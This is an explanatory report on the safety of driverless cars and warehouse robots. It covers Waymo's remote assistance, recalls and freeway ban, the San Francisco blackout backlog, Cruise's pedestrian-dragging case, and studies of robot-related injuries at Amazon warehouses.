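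In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). That is encouraging, but violations that no camera or police officer sees rarely lead to citations.

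NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the later incidents. The January case suggests that software alone may not solve the problem, since an update that keeps the car stopped cannot help if a worker then clears it to go. The NTSB is investigating the Austin cases separately, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### What the companies disclosed

The table shows what the seven companies told Markey about their workers. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the worker.

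| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Where the workers are | Can they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | United States | Yes, at up to 16 km/h |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No |
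| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | No |

About half of Waymo's workers are in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than a US one. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few workers who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, because traffic rules differ between countries. This concern is reasonable when a worker has to interpret a local signal such as a school bus's stop arm, though the worker who misinterpreted one in Austin was in the United States.

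The companies also described how they manage tiredness. Aurora's workers do 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, uses shifts of under eight hours with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. None of the replies shows which schedule leads to fewer wrong answers.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers step in. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility called its figures confidential and said they could mislead because companies measure assistance differently. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the total has risen or fallen.

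Markey's office interprets frequent assistance as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies suggest, but cautious software may also be the reason. The assistance rate would be more useful alongside the share of answers that were wrong and the share that the software rejected.

The delay figures also leave out the most important part of the wait, which is the time until a worker is free, looks at the scene and answers. This can take far longer than sending the signal. Markey had asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person begins to respond, but the companies that gave figures mostly reported network delays, which are fractions of a second. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent limit for remote assistance.

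Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for network delay and for workers' locations and qualifications, and require companies to report more.

### When too many cars ask at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. This ratio can work if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut can leave hundreds of them needing help at once.

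On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes asked a worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a check Waymo had introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but requests arrived faster than workers could answer them, which left cars standing in streets that were already congested.

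Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, told city supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages of the power cut, The Voice of San Francisco reported. But the number of requests grew as the cut continued into the evening.

### How the wait grows

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, not Waymo's. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 12 requests arrive each minute and most cars get an answer quickly. During a power cut, 30 arrive each minute, ten more than the workers can answer.

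| Time since the power cut began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 30 minutes |

Each worker is as fast as before, but the wait grows as long as requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them. If the rate drops back to 12 requests a minute after an hour, the workers can reduce the backlog by only eight requests a minute, so clearing it takes another 75 minutes.

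The company could prevent this queue by having 15 workers available or by cutting the number of requests by a third. Waymo chose to reduce requests by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in conditions where Waymo once thought them necessary. The benefit therefore depends on how often workers had caught real mistakes, which Waymo has not published.

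Unlike the queue in the example, a real queue eventually levels off, because waiting cars do not keep adding requests, but its stationary cars also create new problems for the cars behind them. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Workers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

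### The cost of the San Francisco backlog

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops, which leaves up to 64 after which somebody had to retrieve it. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to confuse stops with cars.

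The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third to make room for more crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". These three cases are consistent with that description, but each could have had serious consequences.

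SFMTA warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and most of the calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. The agency also believes its records miss many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension prevented new trips but did not free the cars that were already stuck. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". SFMTA's filing supports this. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, so Waymo had some warning that it could not handle a surge.

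Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on November 23, 2026, because storms were approaching. Its cars had contributed to traffic jams during flooding the week before. Keeping cars off the road avoids the queue, but it works only for emergencies that can be forecast, unlike an earthquake, which would catch the fleet in traffic.

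### Where a stopped car is safe

Stopping protects people when the main danger is the car's own movement, but it can increase the danger when something else is moving towards the car. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo stopped partway through a U-turn, sideways across the road, and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car away. The episode lasted under three minutes and the ambulance took another route, apparently without serious consequences.

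Stopping on a railway is especially dangerous. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks in central San Diego. The crossing gates came down, the warning lights flashed, and the car reversed through a gate arm to get clear. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks and reversed* relies on press reports and records damage to the barrier but no collision with a train.

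Breaking the gate was probably the right decision by then, whether a person or the car made it. A human driver trapped between the gates should do the same, because breaking a barrier does far less harm than colliding with a train. The earlier decision to enter the crossing deserves more attention, because a car that waits until there is enough room on the far side will not need to choose between the gate and the train. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials repeated their call for more local control over driverless cars after the incident.

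### When pulling over did the harm

A car that stops in its lane blocks traffic and may get hit from behind, so pulling over seems sensible. Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, had programmed its cars so that they pulled over after some collisions. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped.

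The Cruise car then tried to pull over while the woman was underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries. In a recall report filed with NHTSA the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane.

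The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The old rule would have been reasonable after a minor scrape with another car. It failed because the software misidentified what had happened and the car could move before a person checked.

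The response to a Waymo crash in January 2026 followed a safer order. In Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old ran into the road from between stationary vehicles, and a Waymo that had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit her. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. Blocking a lane in the meantime was worth it to make sure that nobody was underneath the car.

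### Specifying the minimal risk condition

Under the SAE standard, a car may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, moving out of traffic or returning to its depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. The standard defines this condition only in terms of reducing the risk of a crash, so a car could meet the definition while blocking an ambulance.

Designers choose what triggers the stopping manoeuvre, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection, and rank the places where the car should try to stop. They also limit how it gets there and set the conditions for moving again. UN Regulation 157 specifies some of this for Level 3 cars, which should normally slow down at no more than 4 m/s² and must switch on their hazard lights. From 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes about 24 metres, so the car may have to stop beyond the point where it detected the problem.

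No single choice works everywhere:

| Situation | If the car stops at once | If it keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Fast motorway lane | A vehicle behind may hit it | It can reach the shoulder, if there is one |
| Railway crossing | A train may hit it | It can clear the tracks |
| Person trapped under the car | The person has the best chance | It may drag or crush them |
| School bus loading children | It obeys the law | It may hit a child |
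| Narrow street near a fire | It may block fire engines | It may find nowhere to pull in |

A designer can write a separate rule for each row, but the car must then identify which row applies. Cruise's software had different responses for different types of collision and selected the wrong one. The software is most likely to need the fallback when a sensor has failed or the scene is unfamiliar, which is also when it is most likely to misjudge its surroundings.

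A remote worker can sometimes make a judgement that the car can't, as in Santa Monica, but the car also needs a fallback that works without one. Aurora's lorries pull off the road if no worker responds to a request. Motional's and Nuro's cars bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection. Markey's report objects that this assumes the car can find a safe place without help, when it may have asked for help because it couldn't find one.

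In a large disaster, blocked roads could prompt hundreds of requests for help while a failed phone network stops workers from receiving them. SFMTA wants California to require each company to plan for such emergencies and rehearse the plans with city agencies. Until a company's staff can reach a stranded car, the police officers and firefighters already there have to move it.

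## Do driverless cars obey police, firefighters and road workers?

Driverless cars often follow directions from people on the road, but not reliably. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and one was in a collision after something came between it and the officer directing it. Both problems led to recalls in November.

### Why a raised hand is harder than a red light

A traffic light stays in one place, so a company can mark on the car's map where the software should look for it, but an officer may stand anywhere in the junction, wear a raincoat over the uniform and wave at three lanes in turn. The software has to recognise the gesture, work out which vehicles it applies to and give it priority over the light, because an officer can send traffic through on red or hold it back on green.

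The car must also judge whether the person has the right to give directions. Suppose one in 10,000 people whom a car passes near junctions is directing traffic. The software recognises 99% of them, but also mistakes one in 1,000 of the others, such as somebody hailing a taxi, for an officer. Only about 9% of the people it classifies as directing traffic would then be doing so. Taking the surroundings into account makes the software much more reliable. If the traffic lights are dark and a patrol car is parked across the junction, the chance that a person in the road is directing traffic might be one in two before the software considers the gesture. When the same software then classifies somebody as directing traffic, it would be right about 99.9% of the time.

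A car that stops for somebody without authority usually loses a few seconds, while a car that follows a stranger's wave through a red light may hit crossing traffic. A designer can therefore require much stronger evidence for "go" than for "stop". People can exploit the lower standard for stopping by pretending to be officials, which is a security problem.

Closures are also improvised. A road crew can close a lane with cones an hour after the car's last map update, and a police closure may move along the road. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the "traffic break" that the California Highway Patrol uses to clear debris or protect a crash scene. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and found it confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind anyway.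 Drivers have no sign to follow, so they infer what to do from what the officer seems to want, and the software has to make the same inference.

### Closed lanes before November

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall*. By May 2026, its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two kinds of failure. In Phoenix in April, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one.

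Waymo said its cars may have entered freeway construction zones in May because the software failed to recognise the zones, because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Better cameras might help with the first problem but not the second, because a car can detect the cones correctly and still give them lower priority than the other hazard. Waymo's school bus violations began with a similar error of priority.

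The problem returned after each response, as the table shows. The October and November figures come from the later recall papers, summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled and updated the software |
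| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Included them in the November recall |
| 9 November | 3 | Included them in the November recall; later stopped freeway driving everywhere |

The June update was meant to make the software better at recognizing construction zones, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and to let remote workers help more if a car entered a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

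The software update and the operational changes together did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. The update may still have prevented many entries, but the recall papers don't include the number of closures the cars met, which is needed to tell. The 11 incidents would be a failure rate of about 0.1% if the cars met 10,000 closures between 1 October and 9 November, or 2.2% if they met 500.

### The freeway ban and the two recalls

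In the second week of November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These are probably the three incidents that the recall papers date to 9 November. The next day, according to Rivers, another Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly on to the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

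The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A patrol car weaving across an otherwise open road may not have met that condition. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, because such cars are good at avoiding collisions. The danger is that road workers may step out on to a freeway they believe the police have cleared.

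California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The attempt to pass the traffic break contributed to the decision. The order applies to testing and passenger service on the state's freeways, and lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

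The DMV made the order public on 17 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

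On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record notes that one press report gave the number as 3,871. That is the figure for the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driving on freeways without a driver.

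Waymo had no software fix for the closed-lane problem when it filed the recall, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on one. The cars will stay off freeways until the fix is ready. While they stay off, they pose no danger to freeway workers, but they are no better at recognising a closure.

### When the officer disappears from view

The other November recall concerns cars that might stop for an officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice. A car that entered the junction without permission could cause a crash.

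Waymo filed the recall after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The article does not state what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt.

A driverless car has to remember a hand signal because the instruction still applies after the gesture ends. A red light, by contrast, stays on for as long as drivers have to wait. An officer may raise a palm for two seconds, turn to face another lane, and expect the first lane to wait for half a minute. If a lorry then passes between the car and the officer, the junction appears clear on the car's cameras, perhaps with a green light above it. Software that acts only on what it currently detects would drive on.

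The car could remember the instruction and wait until somebody releases it, but it would then block the junction if the officer left without doing so, as officers do, for instance, when the traffic lights start working again. The software needs evidence that the instruction has ended, such as other vehicles moving off in the same lane, or it can ask a remote worker. However, the remote worker has the same blocked view and may be no better able to answer.

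Waymo finished updating its fleet to handle hand signals at these junctions on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The recall covers software older than an update of 17 September, which suggests that the corrected version took about seven weeks to reach every car. The school bus case is a reason to wait before calling the hand-signal update a success, because most of the violations NHTSA counted in that case came after the school bus fix.

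### Getting in the way of emergency crews

A driverless car can also hinder officials who have given it no instruction. Between January and August 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. Such records probably miss some cases, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody counts how often driverless cars let fire engines through.

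That same month, a Cruise taxi entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The taxi's passenger was injured. Cruise said that its car had identified the fire engine and braked, but that the engine was in the oncoming lane to get round traffic at a red light. The siren meant that the taxi had to give way despite its green light, as it would have for a police officer signalling it to stop, though a human driver might have made the same mistake. The DMV was investigating the crash and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime.

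In the blackout of December 2025 and the Austin shooting of March 2026, the cars that delayed ambulances were already standing still. Yielding to a siren normally means pulling over and stopping, which helps little if the car has already stopped across the only clear lane. The car has to recognise that the crew needs the space it occupies and find somewhere else to go.

### Can these cars still be safer than human drivers?

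Waymo argues that its cars crash far less often than people do. In June 2026 it claimed a thirteenfold (92%) reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 170 million driverless miles (274 million km), TNW reported. By September, according to Rivers, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

Researchers calculate such figures by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places. Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, did this in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted crashes regardless of fault and found 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. Small errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

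However, the researchers who made this comparison worked for the company they were assessing. Serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is based on a small number of events. The human benchmark excluded freeways, where most of the closed-lane incidents happened, so the study can't show how safely Waymo's cars drive there.

A crash rate would also be a poor measure of obedience, even on freeways. The recall papers list 24 closed-lane incidents between April and November 2026. If each had a 1% chance of causing a serious crash, the expected total would be 0.24 crashes, too few to detect in any comparison over 170 million miles. But a 1% chance of a serious crash each time a car drives into the closed lane would still be intolerable for a worker standing behind the cones. The crash rate also excludes delays to ambulances, even if the patient dies.

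Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unusually bad at following directions. TNW argues that roadworks appear on American freeways every day, so a service that couldn't reliably detect them wasn't ready to drive there. The low crash rate doesn't refute this. But it doesn't follow that replacing the cars with human drivers would make the roads safer, because human drivers also enter closed lanes and cause many more crashes elsewhere. A fair test of obedience would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers fail per closure, hand signal and siren.

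### How officials can direct or move a car

If a driverless car doesn't respond to gestures, an official can try to talk to the company. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has applied to driverless cars since 1 July 2026. It requires companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and to fit each car with a two-way voice link, so a firefighter beside the car can speak to a remote worker. The DMV's 2026 regulations require companies to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. This limit addresses the long waits dispatchers had during the San Francisco blackout, but a quick answer is not much help unless the person who picks up can get the car moved.

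Under the same law, an emergency official can also send a company an electronic message marking out a zone, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This suits a large fire or a shooting, where officials would otherwise have to deal with each car separately. It works less well for cars already stuck inside the zone, such as one that has stopped because hoses cover the road.

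An exclusion zone would also have done little to prevent the attempt to pass the traffic break. A patrol car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.7 km in two minutes, so it would have left a small zone before the company had to act. For roadworks, advance notice from the road authority usually works better, but it helps only if the crew closes the planned lanes at the planned time.

When nothing else works, somebody has to drive the car manually, as the police officer in Austin did. The car must first stop driving itself, so that it doesn't steer or brake against the person at the wheel. It must also unlock its doors for officials without unlocking them for everyone. This method ties up an officer during an emergency, and it doesn't work for a taxi built without a steering wheel. A crew would have to tow or push that taxi.

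These methods work only if officials know about them beforehand. California requires each company to give police and fire services a plan explaining how to contact its staff, tell whether a car is driving itself and remove it from the road. The details vary between companies, so a crew in a city with several fleets must remember several procedures. A common procedure would be easier to learn and to use in an emergency.

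Assembly Bill 1777 also gave police a way to cite cars that have no driver to ticket. Since July, officers have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." These notices could give the DMV a better record of violations than crash reports do, though only of violations that an officer witnesses or can establish afterwards. A notice does not by itself take a car off the road, but the DMV can do so by restricting a company's permit, as it did with Waymo in November before any of the cars had hit a road worker.

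## Do warehouse robots make work safer or more dangerous?

Warehouse robots seem to prevent some severe injuries while making milder ones more common. They conflict with workers over space when a robot strikes or traps someone, and over pace when a robot system brings goods faster than a worker's back and shoulders can bear over months or years. Scanners and stop buttons can prevent collisions, but they don't slow the flow of goods to a tired worker.

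### How often robots strike or trap people

Three US studies have counted people killed or injured by robots at work. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the severe injury reports that employers file with the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, read insurance claims for workplace injuries, most of which kept the worker off work for a week or less.

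| Analysis | What it counted | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | Accidents causing severe injury, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio injury claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%); the rest unclear |

Most of these cases happened in factories. Manufacturing accounted for 32 of the 41 deaths and three-quarters of the Ohio claims. Only four Ohio claims came from the sector that covers transport, warehousing and utilities. According to Sanders and colleagues, fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

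These counts don't show that mobile robots are safer than fixed ones, because nobody has divided them by the number of robots or the hours people spend near them. South Korean data allow a rough comparison of accident rates between manufacturing and other sectors. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents there from 2009 to 2019, of which 355 were in manufacturing. Manufacturers had 89% of the country's industrial robots, so they had about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors, a much smaller gap than in the raw counts.

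The US records also miss cases. Layne's search terms did not include "autonomous mobile robot", and the census had no separate code for robots, so Layne believes 41 is probably an undercount. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more deaths over a shorter period, so the total evidently depends on how researchers search and what they count as a robot. In Ohio, financially stable employers can insure themselves instead of joining the state scheme, so the claims may leave out some large warehouse operators.

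Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the study's 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible because claims fell even as factories adopted more robots. But the study did not measure how many people worked near robots, and its last year was 2020, when the pandemic disrupted factories.

### Why maintenance is so dangerous

At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 maintenance deaths with a recorded task, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs take workers inside the fence or within reach of the arm, where the usual protection no longer keeps them apart from the machine.

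A robot that has stopped may still be on, and a signal from its sensor can restart it. If a worker who believes the robot is off removes a carton blocking the sensor, the robot can start moving with the worker's arm or head in its path. It may have no sensor that can detect the worker. The standard precaution is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. In the deaths that Layne describes from official investigations, nobody had properly powered down or locked out the robot.

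Mobile robots pose the same danger. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. In a Washington State warehouse, a worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker to death. That accident resembles the factory deaths more than a collision in an aisle.

### Two cases that people often misreport

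In November 2023, a robotic arm killed a man at a centre in South Korea that packed peppers and other vegetables. He worked for a robotics company and had come to check the machine. The arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Police told reporters that the machine just picked up boxes and put them on pallets, and was too simple to have mistaken him for a box of vegetables, as many news reports had said. Security footage showed him approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. "Mistaken" implies that the robot could tell people from boxes. If it couldn't, better recognition software would have been a new safeguard rather than a repair.

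The other case happened at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, in December 2018. Local officials said that an automated machine accidentally punctured a can of bear repellent, releasing concentrated capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. The fumes sent 24 workers to hospital, one of them in a critical condition. Some retellings make this sound as if a robot attacked the staff. The machine could cause these injuries without approaching anyone, so a system that stops robots near people would not have prevented them, but safer packaging or separate storage for such cans might have.

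### How robots change the pace of work

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks between shelves to collect the items in each order. In many Amazon warehouses, low robots carry the shelves to a picker who stands at a workstation, which has removed nearly all the walking. Robert Morua, a manager at one of these sites, told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles (32 km) a night as a picker.

But walking also put time between reaches and used different muscles. At a workstation, another shelf arrives as soon as the picker finishes with the last. The shelving units are about 2 metres tall, according to the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, so workers who fill or empty them may have to stretch and bend all day. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting in online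 posts, but some said they had to pick two or three times as many items as colleagues at other sites. Some described burnout or "zoning out".

Managers, not robots, set the pace of work, so a company could keep the robots and ask for fewer picks. Amazon says its expectations reflect what a site's workers are achieving in a given week, and that the vast majority meet them. This shows that people can work at that pace for a week, but not that they can keep it up for years without injuring their backs. If workers speed up because they fear missing the target, they may also raise the next one.

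### Fewer severe injuries, more of the others

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon sites with and without robots. Its data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but not missed work.

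The catalogue entry for the working paper, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), lists the method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". A simple difference-in-differences study compares how injuries change over time in two groups of sites, which cancels out lasting differences between them, such as the age of the buildings. A third comparison helps remove other influences that affect the two groups differently. The method is stronger than comparing averages, but Amazon did not assign robots to sites at random, so some other change at the robotic sites could still have affected the results.

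The rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The workload increases in these periods while the robots and the building stay the same, which supports the idea that a faster pace caused the rise. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of it to faster work. But busy periods also bring longer shifts and new recruits, so they don't isolate the effect of speed.

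Total injuries can rise even when severe ones fall. Suppose a traditional site has four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. Applying the study's percentages gives the following result.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Traditional site | Robotic site |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4 | 2.4 |
| Non-severe | 4 | 7.1 |
| Total | 8 | 9.5 |

The total number of injuries rises by 18%, although fewer people are hurt badly enough to miss work. If the traditional site instead had six severe injuries and two non-severe ones, the total would fall from 8 to about 7.1. With these percentages, robots increase the total whenever non-severe injuries make up more than 34% of injuries at the traditional site.

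Whether the robotic site in the table is safer depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a non-severe one. A broken hip is clearly worse than a sore wrist, but some strains become chronic. A worker who has shoulder pain for ten years but never takes a day off for it still counts as a non-severe case.

### Why journalists found the opposite

A 2020 investigation seemed to show that robots made serious injuries more common. Reveal, a news outlet run by the Center for Investigative Reporting, obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Its reporter Will Evans found that serious injuries were over 50% more frequent at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019, according to Marketplace (2020). OnLabor cites a union coalition's estimate that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% above the rate at non-robotic sites.

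Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. In this debate, "serious" injuries are usually those that lead to time off or lighter duties, whereas Burtch and colleagues count only those that lead to time off as "severe". A strained wrist that puts a worker on light duty for two weeks is therefore serious but not severe. This is how serious injuries in the table above could rise by up to 18% while severe ones fell by 40%.

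The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. For Burtch and colleagues' percentages to produce a 50% rise in the total, non-severe injuries would have to make up about 77% of injuries at traditional sites. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the sites. Robots that carry shelves suit small goods, while other warehouses handle bulky ones, and the two kinds of work injure people in different ways. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) points out that Reveal's figures show a correlation. The figures could not separate the effect of robots from the effects of other differences between the sites.

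Amazon objected to the "serious injury" label and said that the time it gives workers to recover inflated the numbers. This is reasonable, because a company records a lost-time injury if it sends an injured worker home but not if it finds them a desk job. But the same distinction casts doubt on the more favourable finding. If robotic sites were better at finding light duties for injured workers, severe injuries would fall and non-severe ones would rise without anyone being safer. This could account for both of Burtch and colleagues' percentages if severe injuries were about twice as common as non-severe ones at traditional sites. It more likely explains only part of the change, since robots do remove some heavy lifting and long walks.

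### Amazon's injury rates

US employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid or leads to time off, restricted work or a job transfer. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, uses these records to calculate Amazon's injury rates. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the committee, opened the investigation in June 2023. The table compares Amazon's warehouses with the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees.

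| Year | Amazon, recordable injuries per 100 workers | Large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon replied that between 2019 and 2023 its recordable injury rate fell by 28% and its lost-time injury rate by 75%. The committee's figures confirm the fall in recordable injuries, but the 2019 rate was unusually high, 24% above the 2017 rate, so the fall from 2017 to 2023 was only about 10%. Lost-time injuries may have fallen much more steeply because injuries became milder, because Amazon found more light duties for injured people, or both.

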